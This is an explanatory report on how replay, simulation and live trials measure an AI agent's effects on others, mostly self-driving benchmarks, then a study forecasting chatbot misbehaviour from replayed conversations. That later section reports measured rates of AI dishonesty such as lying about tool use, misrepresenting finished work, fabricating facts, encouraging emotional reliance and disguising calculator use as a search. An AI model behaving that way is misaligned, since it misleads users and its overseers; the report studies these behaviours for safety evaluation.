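# How well replay, simulation and live trials reveal an AI agent's effects on others

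## What does it mean to measure an agent's effect on others?

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on its surroundings as well as producing text or predictions. It may drive a car, trade shares, negotiate a price or answer a company's customers. Developers usually evaluate an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. But its actions also affect the people, firms and other machines around it. To measure these effects, an evaluator has to include those others in the test as recordings, simulations or live participants. How much the test can reveal depends heavily on which of these the evaluator uses.

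In this report, "the agent under test" means the AI system whose effects the evaluator wants to know. "The other actors" means the people, firms, vehicles and AI systems that share its environment.

A self-driving car turns from a side street into a busy road, and the driver behind has to brake hard. The car then reaches its destination on time without hitting anything. Common scores for self-driving cars do not measure its effect on the other driver. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a driving benchmark that recreates recorded traffic at 15 Beijing intersections, uses two such scores. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time without a collision or traffic violation. The driving score multiplies the completed fraction of each route by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages over routes. Both scores drop if the car hits someone, but neither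 has a term for forcing another driver to brake.

The European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems cover the effect on other drivers. When an automated vehicle merges while turning, traffic with right of way "should not have to decelerate". The rules also set a minimum time to collision, calculated for an approaching driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared.

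However, an agent that affects another driver is not necessarily at fault. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal of April 2026 concerning draft United Nations guidance on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic. The proposed wording would allow an automated car to use an on-ramp or wait at an unprotected turn even though others have to adjust their speed. Judging whether an effect is acceptable is separate from measuring it, and is hard to do without the measurement.

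### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Let Y_j stand for some outcome of actor j, for instance how hard the driver behind brakes. The agent's effect on j is then

Y_j(agent) − Y_j(baseline)

where the first term is the outcome with the agent present and the second is the outcome for the same actor, in the same circumstances, under a stated alternative. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) illustrates them with a person who either takes a drug or does not, and repeats the statistician Paul Holland's name for the difficulty that follows, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Nobody can observe more than one of the two outcomes. The driver either met the self-driving car at that junction at that moment or she did not.

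The comparison must also specify a time, as the definition in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) does, because the effect two seconds after the merge may be quite different from the effect after a year of such merges. The outcome for j may also depend on which systems drive the other cars on the road, a problem that experimenters call interference.

An agent's effect is the outcome with the agent minus the baseline outcome without it, and each testing method supplies a different part of this subtraction. A log, meaning a record of what all participants did in the past, contains outcomes from a time when the agent under test was absent or was a different system, so at best it provides the baseline. A live trial provides the outcome with the agent, and the evaluator has to estimate the baseline from other people or other times. Only a simulator can produce both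 outcomes for the same actor. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment for studying side effects, copies the starting state, runs the copy for the same number of steps without the agent's actions, and compares the results. Because small disturbances can make two runs diverge widely, it compares distributions of outcomes over many runs instead of single final states. However, both outcomes in a simulator come from a model, so errors in the modelled actors carry over into the measured effect.

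### The choice of baseline

Suppose an AI agent settles a customer's refund in six minutes. Its effect on her depends on what we compare it with. Compared with a human clerk, who would have taken nine minutes, the agent saved her three. Compared with its previous version, which would have taken five, it delayed her by one. Compared with having nobody on duty, it got her the refund.

Researchers on side effects have most closely examined the seemingly neutral choice of comparing against "no agent". They try to train agents that disturb their surroundings as little as possible, so they have to define what "undisturbed" means. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) sets out three candidates. The first is the state of the world when the agent started, which attributes every later change to the agent, including a traffic jam that would have formed anyway. The second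 is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing throughout. The third, the stepwise version, is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, which isolates what that action added.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define as a baseline for measuring an agent's effect on others. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a car whose driving software does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Compared with that baseline, almost any driving looks like a benefit to others. The paper also distinguishes an agent that is present but inactive from one that was never deployed, since an agent's presence alone can change what others do. For example, a stationary car in the lane is an obstacle that other drivers wouldn't face if the car had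 stayed in the garage.

Their paper also describes a case in which two inaction baselines disagree. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door and closes it behind itself. Had the door stayed open, wind would have knocked over a vase. Compared with the agent never having acted, the effect is zero, because the vase is intact either way. Under the stepwise baseline, if the evaluator projects each action's consequences forward, opening the door counts as breaking the vase, and it still counts after the agent closes the door.

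For driving, regulators have mostly settled on a human baseline. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved global rules under which an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules are not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and the text counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. A competent driver is a stricter baseline than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. An agent that beats the average may still be worse for others than a careful person would be. A related idea, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits to a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, compares an agent with one that hands every decision to a human.

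A company about to ship an update usually wants the previous version as its baseline. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to ship, but it hides any harm that both versions share. None of these baselines is correct in general, but an evaluator can state which one they used alongside the measured effect.

### Four kinds of effect

The simplest kind of effect is direct contact, such as when the agent hits a cyclist or sends a customer the wrong amount of money. The effect can occur without the other actor doing anything.

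An immediate response is what another actor does because of the agent within the same encounter, such as a driver braking behind the agent's car or a negotiating partner raising an offer. US crash reporting captures some of these responses. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's impact, even if it touched nothing itself. The data therefore include cases where a merging car makes another driver swerve into a barrier, but not cases where the other driver brakes hard and avoids a crash.

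Much of an agent's effect on an outcome can come through how others respond to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, work through a hospital case in which an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician may override them. The AI suggested treatment C and the patient did badly. Treatment E might have been better, but possibly only because suggesting it would have prompted the clinician to act differently. To isolate the clinician's part in the effect, the researchers compare what actually happened with two hypothetical versions. In the first, the AI suggests E. In the second, treatment C and all the AI's later choices stay as they were, but the clinician acts as she would have if the AI had suggested E. Any difference in the patient's outcome between the second version and what actually happened is the part of the effect that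 passes through the clinician. Calculating it requires knowing how she would respond to a different suggestion, which a test that holds her behaviour fixed cannot show.

Adaptation over time happens as people encounter an agent repeatedly. Drivers may start cutting in front of cautious robot cars once they learn that the cars always give way. Customers may discover which phrase gets an agent to give a refund. An agent's effects can therefore differ between week one and month six even if the agent hasn't changed.

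Finally, agents can change conditions for the whole population, such as prices, congestion and norms of behaviour. A thousand copies of a trading agent can move a price for investors who never traded with any of them, and a fleet of slow cars can lengthen a commute several streets away. The difference Y_j(agent) − Y_j(baseline) may be tiny for each j but large in total. An evaluator who watches only the people the agent deals with will miss these effects.

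### From replay to live trial

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, describe a driving simulation with two update rules, which also serve to tell the environments apart. At each time step a policy p moves the car under test and a simulator q moves everyone else:

car(t+1) = p(map, history up to t)

others(t+1) = q(map, history up to t)

The history includes what has happened in the simulation so far, so in principle each side can respond to the other.

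Open-loop replay does not simulate the movement of the agent or anyone else. The evaluator shows the agent logged sensor data, asks what it would do next, and scores the answer against the log. The agent then sees the next logged frame, whatever it answered. An open-loop test of a customer-service agent works the same way. The agent drafts a reply, and the transcript continues with what the customer wrote in response to someone else's reply.

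In closed-loop replay, p moves the car and its view changes accordingly, but the other actors still follow the log. *DriveE2E* uses this set-up partly because reactive behaviour for every road user would make large evaluations impractical, and partly because existing reactive models can behave unstably at crowded intersections. Since the other actors move identically whatever the agent does, the measured difference in their speed or braking is always zero, so the set-up cannot show how the agent affects either. Collisions can still occur, but they are not always credible. In one run shown in the paper, the car under test accelerates too slowly and is hit by a trailing vehicle that is repeating a recording and cannot brake in response.

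Reactive simulation uses q. The simplest actors follow rules a programmer wrote, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Other actors are models that learned from logged behaviour. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based cars of an established driving benchmark with learned ones and updates all of them ten times a second. A formula is easy to inspect but produces only the reactions its designer thought of. Learned actors are more varied but hardest to trust in situations the logs do not contain. For agents that talk, the counterpart is a user simulator, a language model that plays the user.

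In a live trial, the agent acts on a working system with real participants, so the evaluator doesn't have to model their reactions. But the participants bear the consequences of the agent's actions, and the evaluator cannot repeat the trial under identical conditions. Yu and colleagues ran no controlled road tests of their own, and one reason they give is that traffic at a real intersection differs with each attempt.

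| Environment | Who controls the other actors | What determines what the agent sees | Effects on others that can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | The log | The log | None; at most, a planned path that crosses a logged one |
| Closed-loop replay | The log | The agent's own actions and the logged movements of others | Direct contact, including false contact |
| Reactive simulation, rule-based actors | Formulas written by programmers | The agent's actions and the actors' reactions | Direct contact and immediate response; adaptation only if the rules include learning; population change only with many actors |
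| Reactive simulation, learned actors | A model trained on past behaviour | The agent's actions and the actors' reactions | The same, with adaptation only if actors carry experience from one encounter to the next |
| Live trial | The participants | The working system | All four, if the trial is long and large enough |

### Realism, responsiveness and validity

Realism is how closely simulated behaviour resembles logged behaviour. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used benchmark for traffic simulators, scores realism by comparing statistics of simulated driving with those of the log. Zhang and colleagues note that the simulator in this benchmark controls every vehicle, including the self-driving one. It therefore never has to respond to a car it doesn't control, and it can score well by staying close to the recording.

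Responsiveness is how correctly the simulated actors change their behaviour when the agent departs from the log. For example, if the logged car drove through a junction but the car under test stops there, the car behind should brake. *ReactSim-Bench* gives the simulator a path for the self-driving car that differs from the recorded one, then checks whether the surrounding vehicles avoid collisions, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways. These checks catch bad reactions, but they cannot confirm that a real driver would have braked at that moment and that hard, because the log only records what drivers did when the car followed its original path.

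A result is valid if it supports the claim drawn from it, and a simulation can produce invalid results for reasons unrelated to anyone's driving. *RECAST* (2026) deals with planners that steer from camera images. Once the car leaves the logged route, it views other vehicles from angles the original cameras did not cover, so the reconstructed vehicles may have missing or distorted surfaces. If the planner then crashes, the flawed images may be the cause.

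A test's validity also depends on the claim it is meant to support, which explains a disagreement over replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with actors that react to the car but tests with logged ones, arguing that reactive actors would mix the tested system's performance with the accuracy of the model controlling them. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) objects that replay cannot adapt to new behaviour by the car, which weakens the evaluation. Replay is reasonable when the claim concerns the car's own predictions and the car stays close to the logged route. The objection holds for a claim about the driver behind the car, because the log fixed her speed before the test began.

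## What can a replay of logged data show, and what does it miss?

On a real road, what other drivers do next depends on what they were already doing and on what the car under test has been doing near them. As a function F with two arguments, that is

others(t+1) = F(others' past, agent's past)

Replay deletes the second argument:

others(t+1) = F(others' past)

The log already contains the output of F, so nobody has to work out F itself. The simulator reads each car's next position from the log and puts the car there.

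In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) used this simplification to train a driving system. They assumed that the car's state and actions don't affect the traffic, so the traffic's starting state determines everything it does afterwards. They admit that this assumption "clearly does not hold", but it let them try out many actions at each recorded moment while calculating only the car's own motion. The resulting system took first place on the leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator in which other traffic does react. Replayed traffic can therefore be good enough to teach a car to drive, though that is less demanding than measuring the car's effects on others.

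If an outcome Y_j depends only on actor j's own movement, as her speed and arrival time do, the measured effect is zero however recklessly the agent drives, because the values with the agent and at baseline come from the same recording. The measured effect can be nonzero if Y_j also depends on where the agent is, as a collision does. A simulator can check whether two cars' outlines overlap even when one car is a recording, so replay can register a collision although the recorded driver never reacts to the agent. Replays of market orders and chat transcripts also miss people's reactions, since the traders and the user repeat what they did in the original data.

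A replay also repeats other drivers' reactions to the original car, whatever the car under test does. If someone slowed down to let the original car merge, she slows down again in the replay, even if the car under test stays in its lane. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* points out that a car trained on replays can learn to wait for a merge gap that is certain to open in the log. In real traffic, the gap might open only if the car starts to move over and another driver gives way.

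### A merge, worked through

Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s and the car under test merges 15 m ahead of her at 12 m/s. No one merged in the log, so she kept her speed there, and the replay repeats it. The gap closes at 8 m/s, and the replay records a crash after about 1.9 seconds (15/8).

A real driver would brake. If she reacts after 0.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 11 m, and within that distance she has to lose the 8 m/s by which she is faster. The constant braking she needs is

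a = 8² / (2 × 11) ≈ 2.9 m/s²

This firm braking, which only just avoids contact, is the agent's real effect on her. The replay instead records a crash that would not have happened and no change in her speed.

The result depends on how quickly she reacts. If she took 1.5 seconds, as the European Union's rules assume, she would have only 3 m left when she started to brake and would need to decelerate at 10.7 m/s². Ordinary tyres cannot grip well enough for that, and the rules allow for only 3 m/s², so she really would crash. The log cannot show how quickly she would have reacted to the merge, because the merge never took place.

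In a gentler merge, the gap starts at 30 m and closes at 5 m/s. After four seconds the gap is still 10 m. If the replay stops there, it records no collision and no change in anyone's driving. But at those speeds the cars would touch after six seconds, so the driver behind has to slow down. If she reacts after half a second, she can avoid a collision by slowing at about 0.45 m/s², which only requires easing off the accelerator. One such slowdown is trivial, but a fleet that causes thousands of them every day may lengthen many people's journeys.

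Replay can show the agent causing harm that a real person would have prevented, and it can miss harm because the person's response is absent. Shortening the replay tends to reduce the first error, since there is less time for false crashes, but increase the second, since the test ends before slower conflicts develop.

Many evaluators leave false crashes out of the score. *TreeIRL* (2025) presents a planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, and tests it in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. The paper warns that a car only slightly slower than the logged one can have "improbable rear collisions". It therefore limits its simulations to 20 seconds and counts only collisions that the car could have avoided by slowing down. It treats rear collisions mainly as a sign of how well the car keeps up with human driving and gives them little weight as evidence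 about safety.

This filter makes sense when the question is whether the planner drives into things. For the driver behind, though, it replaces a false crash with a missed effect. Once the merging car is fully in her lane, the false crash is the only trace of her in the results. Removing it leaves the evaluator with a clean score and no sign that she would have had to brake.

### How often replay breaks down

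Zhang and colleagues measured how replay performs when a car departs from the log in ways that affect others. To build the 2,636 scenarios of ReactSim-Bench, they picked recorded scenes with traffic close by and had a trained planner propose new paths for the self-driving car. They kept paths that differed clearly from the log and brought the car into conflict with someone. They wanted conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid, so they discarded paths that left the road or hit stationary cars, then checked the rest by hand.

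When the team replayed the surrounding traffic, the car collided with at least one vehicle in 83.46% of the scenarios, and the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds at some point in 98.14%. Simulators trained to react produced far fewer collisions in the same scenes, so many of the replayed crashes were probably avoidable. The team selected the scenarios for this kind of conflict, so these percentages don't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary driving.

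Less selective tests give very different results. *nuPlan-R* ran a planner for eight seconds at a time on a set of difficult scenes that were not chosen for departures from the log. The planner's collision rate was 1.53% among replayed cars, 2.33% among rule-based cars and 1.45% among learned ones. The two benchmarks count collisions differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, a planner that has learned to imitate human drivers may stay close enough to the log on most roads for replay to cause few problems.

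Replay can also make a planner look safer than it does in a reactive test. *REINS* (2026) tested its own planner and a strong competitor in recorded highway traffic, then repeated the test with nearby vehicles switched to rule-based driving once an interaction began. Collisions rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for its own planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for the competitor, so both tests ranked the planners in the same order. The replay may have missed real danger, or the rule-based cars may have had collisions that human drivers would have avoided. The collision rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

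Replay has a modest use even when the question is about effects on others. Zhang and colleagues treat a collision under replay as a measure of pressure, meaning that another driver would have had to react at that moment. An evaluator can then use the logged speeds and distances to calculate how hard that driver would have had to brake, as in the merge above. Replay can't show whether the driver would have braked, swerved or sounded the horn.

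### The case for replay

Logged drivers behave like people because the logs record human driving. Zhang and colleagues note that if the car under test repeats the logged path exactly, replaying the other drivers is as close to real driving as a simulation can get. But such a car also affects others just as the original driver did, so replay is most accurate when there is the least difference to measure.

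*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* gives some indirect evidence that real behaviour is worth keeping. In the first second of a test, cars trained among simulated traffic that reacted to them had over 23% fewer collisions than cars trained among replayed traffic. Between four and six seconds, the cars trained on replay did better. The paper's explanation is that simulated drivers can drift or turn passive over several seconds, while logged drivers stay assertive. But the test traffic was also replayed, which may have favoured the cars trained on replay.

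Another advantage of replay is that no model of the other drivers can distort the score, which is why the same paper tests on it. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be. The paper scores the path that a human driver took through each recorded scene. When everyone else is replayed, the human's path scores 93.53 out of 100 on one nuPlan test set and 94.03 on another. Among rule-based reactive cars, the same paths score 80.32 and 75.86.

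The human drove no worse in the second test, but the simulated cars left their logged positions and the human's replayed path could not adjust to them. A planner that can respond to the traffic may lose much less. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a planner by trial and error in simulation, reports scores of 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. A lower score with reactive traffic can therefore come from the planner, the simulated drivers or a mismatch between them.

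Yu and colleagues made a similar trade-off in *DriveE2E*, and they also mention the lack of robust criteria for judging whether a simulated interaction is realistic. This is a good reason to distrust a reactive simulator, but it does not make a replay informative about the drivers that the replay holds fixed.

Some researchers report scores for both replayed and reactive traffic. On the same test set, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) beats an earlier planner by 2.5 points when the traffic is replayed and by 4.73 when it reacts. The paper suggests that the reactive score captures how the car's chosen path changes later interactions, while the replay score mainly reflects the immediate quality of that path. A developer with only the replay scores would have seen about half the difference. Both scores measure the planner's performance, not how much other vehicles had to brake.

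### Short rollouts in NAVSIM

A closed-loop test of a planner that steers from camera images needs a new image for every position the car reaches. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that draws on nuPlan's recordings, avoids this by running the planner only once, on real sensor data, to produce a path for the next four seconds. A simple model of a car then follows that path while everyone else moves as recorded, and the software updates the scene ten times a second.

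Earlier open-loop tests mostly scored a path by its distance from the one the human took, which penalises safe alternatives. *NAVSIM* instead scores what happens along the path. Hitting another road user or leaving the road normally sets the score for that scene to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). Comfort measures only how smoothly the car under test moves, so it doesn't count the discomfort of someone who has to brake behind it.

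The procedure takes little compute, and a planner that always gives the same output for the same input gets the same score each time. *NAVSIM* tested the score by running 151 planners through both this procedure and 15-second closed-loop simulations in nuPlan. The *NAVSIM* score correlated better with the closed-loop results than the older distance-based score did. Replacing replayed traffic with rule-based reactive cars in the closed-loop runs made little difference to the correlation.

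This is good evidence that four-second replays can help rank planners, but weak evidence that they reveal effects on others, because the closed-loop score used for comparison misses much the same things. Neither score penalizes the car under test when someone runs into it from behind, so what happens behind the car has little effect on either score.

On the benchmark, a system with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, and one with cameras all round the car scored 84.0. *NAVSIM* suggests that the rule about rear collisions is partly responsible for the small difference, but does not test this. If so, a developer could remove the car's view of the traffic behind it with almost no drop in its score.

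How sound it is to hold everyone else fixed for four seconds depends on whether anyone has reason to react and how far a reaction would move them. When the car follows a slower vehicle on an otherwise empty road, the assumption is reasonable, because drivers rarely change speed for someone behind them. It fails badly in the 15 m merge, where the driver who brakes at 2.9 m/s² after half a second is 0.4 m behind her logged position after one second, 3.3 m after two and 17 m after four. In the gentler merge, the error in her position is under 3 m after four seconds, but the test still misses that she slowed down.

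Replay also misses errors that build up over time, because the planner never observes the consequences of its first decision. *NAVSIM* therefore recommends using simulators such as CARLA alongside its benchmark. *BLUE* (2026), a driving model, follows this advice by combining *NAVSIM* with three CARLA benchmarks.

### Pseudo-simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that became the second version of NAVSIM. The planner first makes a four-second plan from a real recorded view. The method then tests it again from several places where the car might have ended up. Software renders the views from these places beforehand, after reconstructing the scene from recorded images. The places lie up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at 5 m intervals along the road.

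The planner produces another four-second path from each view. A view counts for more the closer it is to the endpoint x̂ of the planner's first path:

w_i = exp(−‖x_i − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

Here x_i is the starting point of view i, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores. If a planner drifts to the left, that average therefore depends mainly on how well it recovers from the left. The test queries the planner about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 times in an eight-second nuPlan simulation.

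Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's reactive closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. R², the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, was therefore about 0.8 rather than 0.7. Cao and colleagues also checked whether flaws in the rendered images explained the results. One planner scored 62.3 on the original views, 61.0 on rendered copies of them and 44.2 on rendered views from displaced positions. It recognised the road and other vehicles almost equally well in both rendered sets, so most of the fall probably comes from its difficulty in recovering from the displacement.

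Pseudo-simulation no longer replays all the traffic. Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so a car behind can brake during each four-second stage. But the software prepares the second-stage scenes before the planner chooses its actions. The traffic in those scenes has had time to react to a plausible approach, which may differ from the one the tested planner chose. The method works best when a prepared scene is close to the planner's endpoint and the route there has little effect on others. For example, a car that forces its way into a lane and one that waits for a gap could finish in nearly the same spot but affect the driver behind quite differently.

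Cao and colleagues validated the method only against simulation and do not claim that it predicts performance on real roads. They also list the simple traffic as a limitation, since vehicles in the second stage follow the centre line of the road and cannot swerve. The score leaves out a planner's violation if the human driver also broke a rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing a line to pass an obstacle, but bad driving that the human and the planner share can also go unpenalised.

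In nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians still follow the log. Someone who would have stepped back from the kerb because the car was coming too fast therefore walks out exactly as she did in the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, explains that pedestrians and cyclists are hard to model because they are often uncooperative.

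## Can replayed conversations forecast what a new model will do to its users?

In a replayed drive, the recording stops matching the scene once the car being tested leaves the original path. A replayed conversation can avoid this mismatch by ending with the agent's first new reply, before the user responds. OpenAI uses this approach to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the method deployment simulation and test it on several generations of ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

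### From old conversations to a forecast

Let Y be the model that people use now and X the candidate to replace it. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They delete everything after the chosen message, which leaves a "prefix" of each conversation. X then writes the next reply in a set-up that imitates the live product.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add what it finds to their list, fix a grading prompt for each category and have another model grade every reply. They freeze the resulting rates as forecasts. After release they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare. For a category c, the forecast is

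r_c(X→Y) ≈ r_c(X)

where the left side is the rate when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations, and the right side is the rate when X talks to its own users.

Suppose a user asked for the next day's train times, and the old model searched the web and answered. In the replay, the candidate model gives a time and mentions a search it never ran. The grader marks this as lying about tools, and the reply counts towards the forecast. The false information directly affects the user.

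The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat better than agents at work.

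For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of behavior, including forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the April forecasts, which are the main ones, were made without knowledge of the results. However, OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it released the model.

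### How good were the forecasts?

A developer mostly wants to know which problems will get worse. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a forbidden-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

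The forecast rates were also roughly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Such a high correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give the forecasts a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcome, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

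The researchers had registered a tougher comparison with those old rates. They scored each forecast p against the K bad replies found among N real ones:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A forecast scores worse when it gave a lower probability to the count that occurred. Deployment simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and worse in 6 of the 9 that changed less. The table lists examples of both, as rates per 100,000 replies.

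| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, a change no one could have predicted from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. These two results nearly cancel on the registered score, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

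In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, when in fact it tripled.

None of these comparisons reveal what the graders miss, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. If they overlook a subtle form of manipulation, it is missing from both, and the forecast still looks accurate. For the dishonesty categories, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss intentions that the model doesn't write down.

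### Where the error comes from

A forecast can fail because the simulated set-up differs from the live product, or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated the two by simulating GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on prefixes from its own conversations. In logarithms, and with the category left out, the parts add up:

log[r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4)] = log[r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] + log[r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

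The left side is the full forecast error. The first term on the right compares the same model in simulation and in real use, so it measures how closely the simulated environment matches real use. The last term compares results that differ only in the source of the prefixes. The terms can have opposite signs. If a flawed set-up halves the measured rate and outdated prefixes double it, the forecast is right by luck.

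The environment caused the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers had generated the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They suspect this was the main cause, and they have since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem, because a search run today does not return what it returned in March.

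The small error from the prefixes is the more interesting result for effects on users. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations include what people wrote back to GPT-5.4 earlier in the same chat, and they reflect any change in who was using it and for what. If people had reacted to the new model in ways that made it misbehave far more or far less, this error should have been large. It was small, at least for these categories and between 7 and 21 days after release. But three weeks is a short time for habits to form, and all these models were similar chat assistants. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large jump in what a model can do.

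### The reply that never comes

The conversation replay stops before the user replies, so it avoids errors like the false crashes in replayed traffic, but it leaves out the user's reaction to the new model's response.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel her subscription and the candidate model offers her three free months instead. A grader can check whether the offer is honest, but not whether she will accept it, forget about it and pay for another year, because that depends on what she does next. The method therefore estimates a property of the agent's action but doesn't measure Y_j, the outcome for her.

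Even categories that sound like effects on people, such as "emotional reliance", are counts of replies. That category counts replies that encourage a user to depend on the model in a harmful way, whether or not the user becomes dependent. Its forecast was also one of the worse ones, at about a third of the real rate. This may be because GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies in each prefix. If GPT-5.4 fosters reliance over many messages, testing a single reply at the end of another model's conversation would miss much of it. But the faulty pipeline could also have caused the gap, and we can't tell which it was from the rates alone.

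Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating one reply may not capture how user and model adapt to each other. They report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. OpenAI still lists longer simulations as a possible way to improve the method.

The answer is reasonable for the study's claim about how often a model's replies fall into the tracked categories. The prefixes already contain real exchanges, some of them long, and the graders look at only one reply. The answer does not extend to what happens to users afterwards, because the study never measured that with one turn or with several. It also provides little evidence about adaptation over months. Simulating further turns requires a stand-in to write the user's messages, usually another language model. If the stand-in reacts less than a person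 would, extra turns will add nothing to the forecast even where real reactions matter a lot.

Replay can also miss rare harms because they may not appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

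### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise with them. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. The researchers had newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

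Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the graders could not see the model's reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

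*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines more closely where public data fall short. Given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though this behavior did not exist when people wrote those messages. The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. WildChat is a poor match for agents' work, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

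The gap between old and recent prefixes also roughly indicates how much the users matter. People in 2023 were talking to weaker models and had less practice, and the collection attracted volunteers who knew that others would read their messages. Together, these differences raised the average error by about 40%. For common failures in ordinary chat, a two-year-old public dataset is therefore a usable substitute, and an outside auditor could use it to compare companies. No comparable public record exists for agents that issue refunds or edit other people's files.

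### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

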